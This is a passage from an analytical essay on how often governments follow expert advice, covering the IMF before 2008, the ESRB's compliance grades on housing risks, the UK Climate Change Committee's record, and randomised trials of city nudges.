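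The *Global Financial Stability Report* had mentioned many of those risks, including complacent investors and complex products that might become hard to sell. But it described them in general terms, did not estimate how large the losses might be, and assured readers that the big institutions were sound. The *World Economic Outlook*, which set the tone of the IMF's public statements, was more optimistic. In April 2007 it reported that the risks to the world economy had fallen since the previous September.

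The IMF's advice to individual countries was worse, because it praised the practices that were leading to the crisis. The Fund approved of light regulation in the United States and Britain and encouraged other countries to follow. It told Germany that its banks were not yet profitable enough and needed to innovate, and it noted that Canada's conservative banks earned less than American ones. Some of the rules that the IMF wanted such countries to loosen helped protect them when the crisis came. Iceland's banks grew from about the size of the national economy in 2003 to almost ten times its size, and the Fund's 2007 report called the country's medium-term prospects "enviable". A government that followed the IMF's advice closely in these years would have made itself more vulnerable.

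The evaluators wrote with hindsight, but they also cite warnings from the time. The FBI described mortgage fraud as an "epidemic" in 2004, and by mid-2006 the American press was full of stories about a housing bubble. In spring 2005, a member of the IMF's executive board said that the staff's favourable assessment described "the calm before the storm". Rajan's speech went on the Fund's website, but it had no effect on the Fund's work programme or its main reports. People most often told the evaluators that colleagues had thought his scenario improbable. Rajan had thought so too, but he argued that an improbable event could be very costly. Others blamed a dispute over who should handle financial questions.

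The evaluation also explains why the staff did not speak up. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office describes a close group of economists who believed that markets would largely police themselves. They were reluctant to contradict American and British officials, who had better data and many well-qualified economists. Departments seldom shared their work, and almost half of the staff surveyed in the departments that dealt with individual countries rarely or never used the *Global Financial Stability Report*. Several senior staff said that strongly contrary views could "ruin one's career". According to staff and managers, American officials did not openly press them to change their findings, though some other large countries did. Many staff censored themselves anyway, because the largest shareholders own most of the Fund. The evaluators acknowledge that their ranking of these causes is a judgement.

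Caygill's point about timid committees applies here on a much larger scale. The IMF's views typically matched the Federal Reserve's, so its financial advice would show a high rate of agreement with American policy, but only because the IMF had adopted the views of the people it advised.

Missing information was a problem, but the evaluators did not consider it a core reason for the failure. Staff already had figures on credit growth, household debt and high-risk products, and ignored or misread them. In April 2008 the IMF estimated that losses in the financial sector could reach $1 trillion, using data that had already been available to it. The Fund had praised the American system despite gaps in the data, and had warned emerging economies about which it knew less. Teams working on rich countries usually received the information they asked for.

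Between 2004 and 2007 the IMF repeatedly asked to carry out a full review of the American financial system, and the United States refused outright. A review probably would not have helped, since the Fund's 2006 updates to its reviews of Britain and Ireland were both reassuring.

### How many warnings were false alarms?

After a crisis, it is easy to find someone who predicted it, but harder to find out how often the same people, or others like them, predicted crises that did not happen. No one seems to have counted these false alarms systematically, though the surviving documents contain many of them.

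William White, a former chief economist of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), offered one explanation for why its warnings were ignored. The BIS had warned since the Asian crisis of the late 1990s that excessive credit would cause a collapse that would begin at the edges of the world economy and move to the centre. When this did not happen for more than a decade, he said, the BIS became "the little boy who cried wolf" and people stopped listening. The crisis eventually began at the centre. Because the warnings gave no date, they could turn out to be early but could never be proved wrong, and officials had some reason to discount a warning they had heard every year.

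The most prominent false alarm concerned the dollar. The BIS warned in 2005 that America's external deficit could eventually cause a disorderly fall in the currency, and the IMF made this its main concern for years. The IMF showed that it could repeat a clear warning, with named countries and specific remedies, and in 2006 and 2007 it brought the United States, China, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the euro area together to discuss the problem. The disorderly fall did not occur. During the crisis, investors bought dollars for safety and world interest rates fell to new lows.

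Later warnings have a mixed record as well. The Irish Times' *Bank's policy proposals have serious flaws* argued that the BIS, by then famous for having been right, was too fatalistic about the output lost in a crisis, since the United States had fully recovered from the Depression by the 1950s. The BIS's *So far, so good* (2024) reported that the worst fears about the years after Covid-19 and the invasion of Ukraine "did not materialise", although the bank still saw financial weaknesses. White is still writing, and the website that carries his Prague lecture, *Whither monetary and financial stability?* (2003), also lists two items from February 2026, *The run on fiat currency* and *Tremors have started*.

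The BIS's *78th Annual Report*, published in 2008, compared the crisis with those that followed the credit booms before 1873, the late 1920s and the Japanese and Asian crises of the 1990s. This comparison cannot show how often credit booms end badly, because it leaves out the booms that ended quietly. The IMF's screening of emerging economies is weak evidence for a similar reason. In September 2007 it rated every country that later asked for an emergency loan as moderately or highly vulnerable, but a screen that rated all countries vulnerable would have done the same. In 2009 IMF staff showed that a new version for rich countries, using data available in 2006, would have picked out the United States, Britain and Iceland, but they had designed it already knowing which countries the crisis had hit.

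None of this makes Rajan wrong. Suppose the true chance of a meltdown was 2 per cent a year. An adviser who said so would be right, but ten years would still pass without a meltdown about four times in five. One such warning therefore cannot be judged fairly by whether a meltdown followed. A fair judgement needs many warnings, each with a stated probability and a date, and speeches and annual reports seldom give either. Authorities also seldom have to respond to them. After the crisis, the European Union addressed this by creating a board to which authorities must justify any failure to follow its recommendations.

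An official who has no reliable estimate of how often warnings are wrong can still ask how much harm it would do to act on a false one. Following the BIS's advice on interest rates could have done a lot of harm. A central bank that had raised rates whenever the BIS was worried after 1997 would have put people out of work for a decade before the crisis arrived. Rajan's pay rule would have done little harm if he was mistaken, because some investors already demanded something similar. It might not have prevented the crisis, but there was a case for trying it even if a crisis was unlikely.

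## The European Systemic Risk Board and the duty to act or explain

The European Union set up the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) in 2010 to watch for dangers to the financial system as a whole. The president of the European Central Bank chairs it, and the governors of the national central banks are among its voting members. Its work also covers Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The board can issue a warning, which describes a danger, or a recommendation, which asks a named authority to take a particular step by a deadline. It cannot give orders, but the addressee of a recommendation has to reply. Nobody had to answer the warnings that the BIS and the IMF gave before 2008.

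### How the duty works

Article 17 of the board's founding regulation requires the addressee of a recommendation to tell the board, the European Parliament, the Council of the EU and the European Commission what it has done, or to justify doing nothing. A small team of specialists from the board's member institutions, mainly central banks and financial supervisors, then grades the reply. No assessor grades their own authority. An authority that acted gets one of five grades, from "fully compliant" to "non-compliant". One that did not act gets either "sufficiently explained" or "insufficiently explained". If the first grade is poor, the assessors invite the authority to send more information before deciding the final grade.

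According to the ESRB's *Recommendations* page, the board decides case by case whether to publish a recommendation, taking into account that publicity can encourage compliance.

The duty to reply does not apply to warnings, and the board's early warnings about housing did not achieve much. It warned eight countries in 2016, according to the ESRB's *Compliance report* (2024). By the end of 2021 it had decided that the seven still in the EU had all done too little, and had sent each of them a recommendation. Of the five countries it warned in 2019, only Germany later received a recommendation. The first group probably had harder problems, so this difference is weak evidence that warnings became more effective.

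### Six housing markets

When house prices fall sharply, banks can lose money on mortgages and indebted households may spend less, which can hurt the rest of the economy. In June 2019 the board sent housing recommendations to Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden. Depending on the country, it asked them to monitor the risks, make banks hold more capital to absorb losses, change housing and tax policies that encourage debt, or limit what households could borrow.

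Limits on borrowers come in two main forms. A loan-to-value limit caps the loan as a share of the home's price, which mainly protects the lender if the borrower defaults. With a 90 per cent limit, the buyer of a €300,000 home can borrow at most €270,000, so the price can fall by a tenth before the home is worth less than the loan. An income-based limit makes default less likely by capping either the borrower's total debt as a multiple of income or the share of income that goes on repayments.

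The ESRB's *Compliance report* (2023) covers 18 sub-recommendations to the six countries. According to its summary, the addressees acted on 13, the assessors could not grade one, and the addressees did not act on the other four. The assessors considered two of those four "sufficiently explained". The country chapters, however, describe five cases in which a government took no new measure, which leaves 12 actions out of the 17 graded sub-recommendations.

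Of the 17 requests, the addressees acted on both requests for monitoring, all three for more bank capital, and all four for changes to housing and tax policy, though Denmark did so only in part. But they acted on just three of the eight requests for limits on borrowers. Luxembourg introduced a binding loan-to-value limit in January 2021. Finland's supervisor advised banks to keep repayments below 60 per cent of a borrower's net income, calculated as if interest rates were at least 6 per cent. Belgium's central bank issued guidance that banks can depart from if they explain why, although the board had asked for binding limits.

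Luxembourg's refusal, one of the five, was harmless because it skipped voluntary limits to concentrate on passing a law for binding ones. The other four came from Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden. A likely reason for the pattern is that few voters notice a bank's capital requirement, whereas a borrowing limit stops particular families from buying a home. In their governing agreement, the Dutch coalition parties ruled out lowering the loan-to-value limit from 100 per cent because that would make it harder for first-time buyers.

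The count of 12 actions also overstates the board's influence. Denmark and Sweden raised their capital requirements in line with strategies their own authorities had already adopted. The assessors gave Sweden full marks for housing reforms that began in 2016, three years before the recommendation. But they did not count Denmark's lending rules from 2014 to 2018, because those rules already existed when the board judged the risks too high.

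### Why grades rose and fell

The grades for the previous round come from the ESRB (2022).

| Country | Grade published in 2022 | Grade published in 2023 | Limits on borrowers by the 2023 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Largely compliant | Largely compliant | Guidance in place of binding limits |
| Denmark | Largely compliant | Partially compliant | No new limits |
| Finland | Partially compliant | Fully compliant | New advisory income limit |
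| Luxembourg | Fully compliant | Fully compliant | Binding loan-to-value limit, no income limit |
| Netherlands | Partially compliant | Largely compliant | No new limits |
| Sweden | Largely compliant | Fully compliant | No new limits, refusal accepted |

Denmark had the weakest result despite a serious household debt problem. Its households owed 241 per cent of their income in 2021, the highest figure in Europe, and 47 per cent of mortgage debt was on interest-only loans. The assessors graded the Danish authorities' monitoring of these risks "fully compliant". The board had also asked the authorities to tighten lending limits and raise the minimum down payment if monitoring revealed such risks, but they did neither. They gave no explanation at first because a general election in November 2022 had left a caretaker government in charge. They later cited falling house prices and the older rules.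 The assessors answered that prices had begun to fall only after the period under review.

The overall grade depended partly on reporting. The assessors convert each grade into points, from 0 for "non-compliant" to 1 for "fully compliant". The content of the measure counts for three quarters of the score, proportionality (whether the response suited the size of the risk) for an eighth, and reporting for an eighth. A total of 0.65 earns "largely compliant". Denmark scored about 0.64 because the assessors marked it down on every item for late information. Without that deduction, it would have scored 0.70 and kept its earlier grade.

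The Dutch grade rose although the government still refused to lower the loan-to-value limit. The assessors judged that refusal "insufficiently explained", which earns no points for content. But in 2023 they also graded a request for housing and tax reform for the first time, and the Netherlands got full marks for it. Without that item, the Netherlands would have scored about 0.56 and stayed at "partially compliant".

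Sweden also left its borrowing limits unchanged, but its supervisor sent detailed evidence. A survey of new mortgages showed that most borrowers could cope with higher interest rates, though in a harsher scenario almost 14 per cent would have spent more than they earned. The assessors accepted this and changed Sweden's grade on the item from "partially compliant" to "sufficiently explained".

Finland is the strongest example in favor of the mechanism. In the earlier round, its supervisor had only urged banks to be careful. After the assessors discussed the low grade with it, the supervisor announced that it would probably recommend an income limit, which took effect in January 2023. But the board had also asked for a binding limit once Finland had amended its law. Because Finland had not done so, the assessors gave that item a weight of zero and rated the country "fully compliant" based on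 the advisory limit alone.

### Full marks for Germany

In December 2021 the board sent recommendations to Germany and Austria, and in July 2024 it published a grade of "fully compliant" for each. Germany received that grade without setting either of the borrower limits the board had asked for.

The board had made four requests of Germany due for assessment. The first was for a loan-to-value limit, binding or not. The German authorities set no limit and instead publicly urged banks to lend prudently. They argued that lending had become safer anyway, citing a credit broker's figures in which the average loan fell from 83 per cent of the home's value in 2019 to 73 per cent in late 2022. The assessors noted that one broker may not represent the market. They also thought that a limit would have been prudent and unlikely to do much harm, and that public statements would probably have less effect.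 They still accepted the explanation, partly because banks had tightened lending as interest rates rose.

The second request was for income-based limits if monitoring showed a need for them. A survey in 2022 found that repayments were taking a larger share of borrowers' incomes, but its definitions were inconsistent, and the authorities said they could not justify a limit on such data. The assessors called inaction "prudent and reasonable". That judgement is defensible for one year but worrying as a general rule, because it gives an authority that collects poor data a ready excuse for not acting. The same data problems lowered Germany's grade on the third request, for monitoring, by only one step, to "largely compliant".

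Germany fully met the fourth request by requiring banks to hold more capital, including an extra buffer of 2 per cent against loans secured on housing.

A "sufficiently explained" refusal is worth 1 point, the same as full action. So Germany's uptake depends on what one counts:

| Way of counting | Result for Germany |
|---|---|
| Requests met or acceptably refused | 4 of 4 |
| Requests acted on, fully or largely | 2 of 4 |
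| Requests fully carried out | 1 of 4 |
| Limits on borrowers introduced | 0 of 2 |
| The board's weighted score | 0.95, "fully compliant" |
| The same score with no content points for refusals | 0.58, "partially compliant" |

The weighted score follows from the ESRB's published weights and grades, and the last row changes only the points for the content of the two refusals. The 0.95 measures whether Germany fulfilled its legal duty to act or give good reasons. The 0.58 is closer to what most people would mean by following advice. In a separate 2023 assessment, the board found that Germany only partially met its policy criteria, a less generous view than the compliance grade.

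The refusals may have been good policy. By the time a loan-to-value limit could have taken effect, most new loans were probably well below it. The compliance grade is not designed to show whether Germany was right. But anyone who used such grades as a base rate for uptake would record Germany as having followed all the advice. The reports' tables mark actions and refusals in different colours, so a reader can correct this error.

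### After the grades

Austria did set binding limits, in August 2022. They capped loans at 90 per cent of the home's value, repayments at 40 per cent of income and terms at 35 years, though banks could exceed them on a fifth of their lending. The binding rule expired on 30 June 2025. The Austrian Financial Market Authority (FMA) replaced it with a circular that contains the same three limits, but a bank may depart from them if its risk strategy covers the extra risk.

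The official reason for ending the rule was that home loans no longer posed a systemic risk, as Austria's financial stability board had found the previous December, according to the WKO's *newsline* (2025), a business chamber's newsletter. There was also political pressure. In a debate that the Austrian Parliament recorded in July 2025, a speaker in the upper house blamed the rule for the construction industry's lack of orders and welcomed its end, to applause from the Freedom Party. That criticism fits badly with the growth in new home loans, which rose by two thirds between January and April 2025, while the limits were still binding, mainly because interest rates fell. The FMA still considered homes significantly overvalued and said that a binding rule might become necessary again.

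The board had asked Austria specifically for legally binding limits. When Belgium relied on guidance instead, the assessors graded it "largely compliant", so Austria would presumably lose its full marks on this item today. Austria's latest published grade is still "fully compliant" because the assessors looked only at the position in June 2023.

Germany and Austria had to report again by 30 June 2025, and Germany's report was due to cover whether it had changed its law to allow binding income limits. The ESRB has not published grades for these follow-ups. Its *Annual Report 2025*, which runs to March 2026, lists three assessments completed during the year and four planned for 2026, but the housing follow-ups are not among them.

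Other measures have since loosened too. Germany halved its extra housing buffer to 1 per cent in May 2025, saying the market had stabilised. Belgium decided to drop its housing buffer from July 2026 and raise its general capital buffer instead. Authorities design such buffers to come down when risks recede, so neither change amounts to abandoning the advice.

### Sharing information about foreign banks

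The board gave its highest grades on a much less contentious subject. In 2019 it recommended that national authorities exchange information about branches of foreign banks when they need it to protect financial stability. The ESRB's *Summary Compliance Report* (2026) rates 28 of the 31 authorities "fully compliant" and the other three "sufficiently explained".

During the four years under review, the assessors found only two exchanges of information made purely for this purpose, involving four authorities. The other 27 authorities had neither sent nor received a request. The assessors still rated 24 of them "fully compliant" because they had signed cooperation agreements, which the board had also recommended. Most of these agreements dealt with ordinary bank supervision, and the assessors had no concrete evidence that anyone had used them to share this information.

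The board also asked the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, to issue guidelines on the exchanges. This request counted for 70 per cent of the agency's grade. The agency issued no guidelines, explained that there were too few exchanges to justify them, and was rated "fully compliant".

The authorities reasonably explained that they already got the information they needed through existing supervisory meetings, and the recommendation had asked them to exchange only what was necessary. But if that is true, the recommendation changed very little.

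### Is a duty to reply worth having?

The duty requires a government to give a reason that others can examine. When the Dutch government defended its 100 per cent limit, the assessors replied that it had produced no evidence that the risks were under control. They cited the Dutch central bank's own warning that households and banks were vulnerable to a fall in prices. The government's representatives did not dispute this on grounds of financial stability, and said that affordable housing was their priority. This exchange shows why a government rejected advice more clearly than most of the British or American cases do. It also lets readers distinguish a disagreement about facts from a choice between aims.

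Repeated assessment also helps. Finland acted between two rounds, and Sweden improved its data on borrowers after assessors criticised it for collecting them too rarely. Germany and Austria had both received warnings years earlier, and they announced new measures in the ten weeks between the board adopting its recommendations and publishing them. The timing suggests that the board influenced them, but house prices were rising quickly at the time, so they might have acted anyway.

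The penalties for ignoring the Board's advice are weak. The Netherlands received the lowest possible mark for its loan-to-value limit in two successive rounds, and the only consequence was that the marks were published. A government that expects to lose more votes by following the advice than by getting a bad mark has no electoral reason to follow it.

The assessors are colleagues of the people they grade. In the 2023 round, three of the six came from Dutch and Luxembourg authorities while both countries were under review. Assessors who expect to be graded next time have some reason to be lenient. In the 2026 round, every authority that answered the assessors' follow-up questions got a better grade. But the assessors did not raise the Danish or Dutch grades on borrowing limits after similar discussions, so they are not always lenient. Central bankers may also be tougher on finance ministries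 than on one another, and in the Dutch case the government, not the central bank, had refused to act.

Finally, the board could protect its record by recommending what its members already intend to do, the problem that Caygill identified in parliamentary committees. The governors on the board come from some of the same institutions that later have to comply. The information-sharing recommendation may be an example, although the board may instead have misjudged the need for it. The 2019 housing recommendations do not fit this pattern, because half of the 18 requests were for limits on borrowers, the kind that governments were least willing to accept.

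## The UK Climate Change Committee: 592 answered recommendations

The European board's assessors judge whether each authority has acted or given a good enough reason for not acting. British ministers have a similar duty to answer the Climate Change Committee, an independent body that advises on cutting greenhouse gas emissions and preparing for a warmer climate. But British law does not provide for anyone to judge their answers. Researchers at the University of East Anglia assessed the answers for 2009 to 2020, in what appears to be the most detailed count of how one government answered one advisory body.

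### Two kinds of advice

The Climate Change Act 2008 requires ministers to set carbon budgets, each limiting the country's total emissions over five years. The committee recommends a level for each budget. The minister must take that advice into account before putting a budget to Parliament and, if the budget differs from the recommended level, must publish the reasons. Both Houses must then approve the budget.

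The committee also gives more detailed advice in its annual progress reports to Parliament, which recommend measures such as a date for ending the sale of petrol cars. The government must reply to the points in each report by 15 October, which usually gives officials about three months.

While Parliament was considering the law, a committee of MPs proposed requiring ministers to accept the Climate Change Committee's advice. The government refused because this would create "a de facto policymaking body", according to Dudley's doctoral thesis, *The UK Climate Change Committee, 2009 to 2020* (2023). The House of Lords did secure the Climate Change Committee a role in adaptation, meaning preparation for the effects of climate change, but the government began replying to its adaptation recommendations only in 2015.

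### Scoring the answers

*The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies* (Dudley, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same replies as the thesis, which gives the fuller figures. From 2009 to 2020 the committee made 700 recommendations, and the government answered 592. Of the rest, 53 repeated another recommendation word for word in the 2020 report, and 55 were adaptation recommendations from before 2015.

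Dudley sorted the replies into five classes that earlier researchers had devised for parliamentary committees. In a full acceptance, the government explicitly agreed and promised to do what the committee recommended. In a partial acceptance, it agreed with the general thrust, or accepted one part and ignored another. A promise to consider the matter counted as non-committal. A partial rejection typically declared the action unnecessary or described some other policy instead.

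| Government's reply | Mitigation (cutting emissions) | Adaptation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted in full | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Accepted in part | 100 | 22 | 122 |
| Non-committal | 153 | 26 | 179 |
| Rejected in part | 209 | 48 | 257 |
| Rejected in full | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| All replies | 484 | 108 | 592 |

On mitigation, the government accepted 105 of 484 recommendations (22 per cent), rejected 226 (47 per cent) and gave a non-committal reply to 153 (32 per cent). On adaptation, it accepted 29 of 108 (27 per cent), rejected 53 (49 per cent) and was non-committal about 26 (24 per cent). In total, it accepted 134 of 592 (23 per cent).

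*When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), a briefing from CAST, the research centre behind the study, gives the share of accepted recommendations that were accepted in full as 2 per cent. That would be fewer than three of the 134 accepted recommendations. The government accepted 12 in full, which is 9 per cent of the 134 and 2 per cent of all 592 replies.

The government gave a plain yes or no to only 34 recommendations, about 6 per cent. In 2019, for example, the committee asked for contingency plans in case developers delayed or cancelled low-carbon power projects. The government replied with a page about existing market schemes and the progress of the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant. Dudley classed this as a partial rejection, but a minister might have called it agreement. Only Dudley classified the replies for the thesis, so the 23 per cent figure depends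 on one person's judgement of often evasive replies.

Even the full acceptances are weak evidence of the committee's influence. Most of the seven on adaptation concerned the national adaptation programme, which the law already obliged ministers to produce. Written replies can also understate the committee's influence. Between 2011 and 2020 it asked ten times for action on overheating in buildings and got only refusals and non-committal replies. In 2021 the government published a plan to reduce the risk, which an official credited to heatwaves and press coverage of the deaths they caused. All ten requests count as failures in the data, though the committee had kept the proposal in circulation.

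The government's acceptance of mitigation recommendations fell from 43 per cent in 2009–2011 to 18 per cent in 2012–2020. In 2019 it accepted one of 48. A founding member of the committee called the early years a "honeymoon period". Staff also thought acceptance fell because the committee had moved from power stations to harder subjects such as home heating. The share of adaptation recommendations that the government partially accepted rose between 2015 and 2019, then fell in 2020.

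### Which recommendations did better

Dudley used logistic regression to estimate how each feature of a recommendation changed the odds of a given reply, with the other features held constant. These estimates are odds ratios, which are not the same as ratios of probabilities. For example, a recommendation with a 20 per cent chance of acceptance has odds of 1 to 4. An odds ratio of 4 raises those odds to 1 to 1, or a 50 per cent chance. The recommendation is then two and a half times as likely to be accepted, not "four times more likely", the phrase used in the article's abstract and in summaries such as the Tyndall Centre's *How to boost the policy impact of climate advisory bodies*.

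The last column of the table shows the main results as percentages, assuming for illustration a starting chance of 20 per cent for acceptance and 50 per cent for rejection.

| Feature of the recommendation | Reply | Odds ratio | Change in chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mitigation** | | | |
| Covers several sectors | Accepted | 4.43 | 20% to 53% |
| Includes a target or deadline | Accepted | 0.41 | 20% to 9% |
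| Concerns buildings | Accepted | 0.47 | 20% to 11% |
| Addresses a department without lead responsibility for climate | Rejected | 2.07 | 50% to 67% |
| Concerns waste | Rejected | 2.19 | 50% to 69% |
| **Adaptation** | | | |
| Repeats an earlier recommendation | Accepted | 4.46 | 20% to 53% |
| Concerns flood risk | Rejected | 4.52 | 50% to 82% |
| Fits existing policy | Rejected | 0.40 | 50% to 29% |

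Dudley also interviewed 36 people, mostly from the committee and the government, who gave several reasons for these patterns. Recommendations that covered several sectors tended to be vaguer, so accepting one left ministers more freedom. Targets made it easier to hold the government to account, and meeting them often cost money. Other departments had to agree to each reply, and they had no grounds to object to existing government policy. Departments without lead responsibility for climate had other priorities. Committee staff recalled that they could hardly get meetings with the housing department, which listened closely to developers worried about building costs.

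The recommendations with higher acceptance rates mostly asked for less, which fits Caygill's warning that weak recommendations inflate a committee's acceptance rate. CAST nevertheless advises other committees to make their recommendations "short, clear, and direct". That is sensible for holding a government to its commitments, but the regressions do not show that it makes acceptance more likely. Dudley did not measure length or clarity, and asking for a single action instead of several made no significant difference to acceptance.

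CAST's advice to repeat recommendations has more support, but only on adaptation. Officials said that by the second or third request, the evidence was often stronger, they had spent more time studying the idea, or a more sympathetic minister had taken office. On mitigation, repetition had no significant effect. The committee called for policies to replace fossil-fuel boilers in at least six reports between 2009 and 2019, and the government rejected the recommendation each time.

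The adaptation results are also fragile. The acceptance model has 15 explanatory variables but only 29 acceptances, and several of its estimates have standard errors above 1,000, a sign that there are too few data. Some findings may also be due to chance. Dudley estimated 123 odds ratios across the six models, so about six would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level even if no feature mattered, and ten were. The result for recommendations covering several sectors is much too strong to be chance, but the one for waste was only just significant.

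The features Dudley measured leave most of the variation unexplained. For mitigation recommendations, they account for about 19 per cent of the variation in acceptance, 15 per cent in rejection and 9 per cent in non-committal replies. For adaptation, the figures are higher, between 28 and 36 per cent, but models with so many variables and so few cases tend to give inflated figures.

The interviewees thought circumstances mattered more than how a recommendation was worded. Money was short, and the Treasury could block anything that needed new spending. Support from business made acceptance much more likely. So did a heatwave or flood in the weeks before the reply was due, though that effect wore off quickly. After Britain's departure from the European Union forced the government to write a new farming policy, ministers accepted three recommendations on farming and land use that the committee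 had been making for years. In October 2009 the committee recommended reforming the electricity market, and the government agreed three months later. An official told Dudley that the government would have done it anyway.

### The record on carbon budgets

By contrast, no government has ever gone against the committee's advice when setting a carbon budget, according to Evans's *Q&A* (2026), an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief. For the seventh and latest budget, covering 2038 to 2042, the committee advised a cut of 87 per cent from 1990 levels. In June 2026 the government proposed that cut, which limits emissions to 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. The Lords voted 61 to 60 to add a statement of regret, but this did not stop the budget (UK Parliament, *Carbon Budget Order 2026*, 2026). The Commons approved it the next day by 329 votes to 93,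 according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026).

The same government can therefore follow the same advisers every time on one kind of question and less than a quarter of the time on another. Officials told Dudley that agreeing to an overall limit was much easier than agreeing to particular policies. The limit is a single number that ministers choose how to meet, and it takes effect long after they set it. The ministers who set the seventh budget will probably have left office well before 2038, but a minister who tells people to replace their boilers hears from them at once.

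The law may also help, because a government that chose a weaker budget would have to publish its reasons, and campaigners could challenge them in court. Groups including Friends of the Earth and ClientEarth have already won High Court cases against two government plans for meeting earlier budgets.

Even on carbon budgets, ministers accepted the committee's number but not all of its reasoning. The committee expected changes in diet and slower growth in flying to contribute to the cuts. The government gives these much less weight and relies more on expensive technology for removing carbon dioxide from the air. It also expects the cost of clean technology to fall more slowly. For these two reasons, it puts the net cost at about 1.2 per cent of GDP a year, against the committee's 0.2 per cent. In its *Response to the Government's Seventh Carbon Budget target* (2026), the committee welcomed the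 decision and acknowledged that the government "must make its own pathway".

The committee's perfect record does not mean that it determined the result. The law requires ministers to set budgets with a view to meeting the 2050 target, which already limited their choice. For the seventh budget, the government considered cuts of 83 and 89 per cent as well as the 87 per cent the committee recommended, and it estimated that its existing plan would achieve 84 per cent by 2040. The committee's influence was four percentage points if ministers would otherwise have chosen 83 per cent, and zero if they would have chosen 87 per cent anyway.

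Britain met its first three carbon budgets, which ran from 2008 to 2022, and most of the emissions cuts came from electricity generation. Later budgets depend more on homes, transport and industry, and the study shows that ministers were especially reluctant to accept detailed advice on buildings.

### What happens after a government accepts

Dudley's count covers the government's written replies but not implementation. Elston and Zhang (2022), in *Does government implement recommendations from the Public Accounts Committee?*, followed a different body's advice beyond the written reply. The Public Accounts Committee is a group of MPs who examine how departments spend money, with help from the National Audit Office. Departments formally accept nearly 90 per cent of its recommendations, compared with about 40 per cent for the other committees that scrutinise departments. Since 2012 the government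 has published regular reports on whether departments have done what they accepted.

Elston and Zhang tracked all 524 actions that the government accepted from the committee's work in the 2010–12 parliamentary session. By November 2020 departments had reported 93.7 per cent of them as implemented and had withdrawn their acceptance of 2.7 per cent. Most of the rest had been overtaken by events or had no update. Departments were often late. Only 110 actions had both a target date and a completion date, and departments finished about a third of these within six months of the original target and two thirds within a year.

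Departments acted fastest and most thoroughly when the committee asked them to change their own management, issue guidance or tighten control of the public bodies they oversee. Recommendations on managing outside contractors and disclosing information came in the middle. Departments were slowest to act on requests for analysis, research and data, and completed them least often, partly because research takes a long time. The fastest types are mostly things a department can do without new money or another department's consent, which is close to what officials told Dudley about climate advice.

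The acceptance rates of 90 per cent for the MPs' committee and 23 per cent for the Climate Change Committee are not directly comparable. The MPs mostly ask departments to run existing policies better, while the climate advisers often ask for new ones. Departments also told the MPs which recommendations they accepted, whereas Dudley judged whether each reply to the climate advisers amounted to acceptance.

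The 93.7 per cent figure has the same weakness, because departments decided for themselves when an action was complete. Elston and Zhang lacked the resources to check every action against the original request, but they found signs that departments exaggerated. In 2011 the committee asked the health department to clarify its rules on personal budgets for social care and to set up a complaints process. The department accepted the recommendation, moved its deadline three times and reported the action complete. But it had dropped the promised appeal system and offered only to do more work on appeals by April 2020.

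## Experiments that gave officials evidence

Nobody can observe what the British government would have done in the autumn of 2020 without SAGE. Experiments avoid this problem by giving evidence to randomly chosen officials and comparing what they do with what officials who didn't receive it do. Because the officials were chosen at random, a clear difference between the groups is probably the effect of the evidence, meaning its influence in the strict sense.

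Few studies have given evidence to officials making real decisions. Others examine what governments did with the results of their own trials, or ask officials to choose between imaginary programmes. Some newer studies use an AI system as the adviser.

### Cities and their own trials

Between 2015 and 2019, 30 American cities ran 73 randomised trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural science to public services. Each trial tested a "nudge", here a new or reworded letter, postcard, email or text message. One city, for example, sent its usual letter to some people with overdue traffic fines and a simpler letter to others, then counted how many in each group paid within three months. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the city wanted from about 15 per cent to about 17.

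Few advisers work in such good conditions. City staff helped design the messages, lawyers and press officers cleared them before the trials began, and sending them cost little. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) spent a year from March 2021 asking every department what it had done since its trial. They counted a nudge as adopted if the department had used at least one of the tested versions after the trial. The cities adopted 20 of the 73 nudges, or 27 per cent.

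The strength of the evidence made little difference to adoption overall. Cities adopted 30 per cent of the nudges that had produced a statistically significant improvement (one too large to attribute easily to chance) and 25 per cent of the others. Adoption depended far more on whether the city had been sending some version of the message before the trial. The table gives the numbers adopted, calculated from the published percentages.

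| Result of the trial | City already sent the message | Message was new | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant improvement | 9 of 10 | 1 of 23 | 10 of 33 |
| No significant improvement | 5 of 11 | 5 of 29 | 10 of 40 |
| All results | 14 of 21 | 6 of 52 | 20 of 73 |

When cities already sent a letter every year, they seem to have used the evidence well, though with 21 trials the difference between 9 of 10 and 5 of 11 could still be chance. When the letter was new, good results did not make cities more likely to adopt it.

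DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia. A department that sends a letter every year already has staff and a budget for it, so somebody only has to change the wording. A letter created for the trial stops when the trial ends, unless somebody decides to restart it and assigns staff to it. It fits this account that the cities that did not adopt a new message sent nothing afterwards, rather than choosing a different wording. Cost explains little, since the gap was nearly the same for emails and texts as for post. Differences in how well cities are run don't explain it either, since the gap persists between trials in the same city.

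The researchers also asked city staff what would help them adopt a successful nudge. Staff said it would help most if decision-makers made it a priority, and they ranked stronger evidence and reminders last.

Although the trials were randomised, this finding is observational. Residents were randomly assigned letters, so the trials are good evidence of how the letters affected them, but whether a department already had a letter was not random. The existing messages also differed from the new ones in other ways. For example, 43 per cent of them concerned collecting money, against 17 per cent of the new ones, and a city has an obvious reason to keep improving a letter that brings in revenue. After adjusting for the policy area, the medium, the seniority of the staff and other features, DellaVigna and colleagues still found a gap of about 60 percentage points.

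DellaVigna and colleagues could not adjust for how much a department cared about getting a response. A department that writes to people every year clearly wants them to respond, while one that tries a new postcard may only be curious. They think the bias more likely runs the other way, because setting up a new mailing for an experiment takes more enthusiasm than editing an old one. Either could be true, but a hidden difference would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

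Before publication, 118 forecasters, most of them researchers, predicted on average that existing messages would have an advantage of 11 points. The actual advantage was 55 points. Government workers came closer, predicting 22 points.

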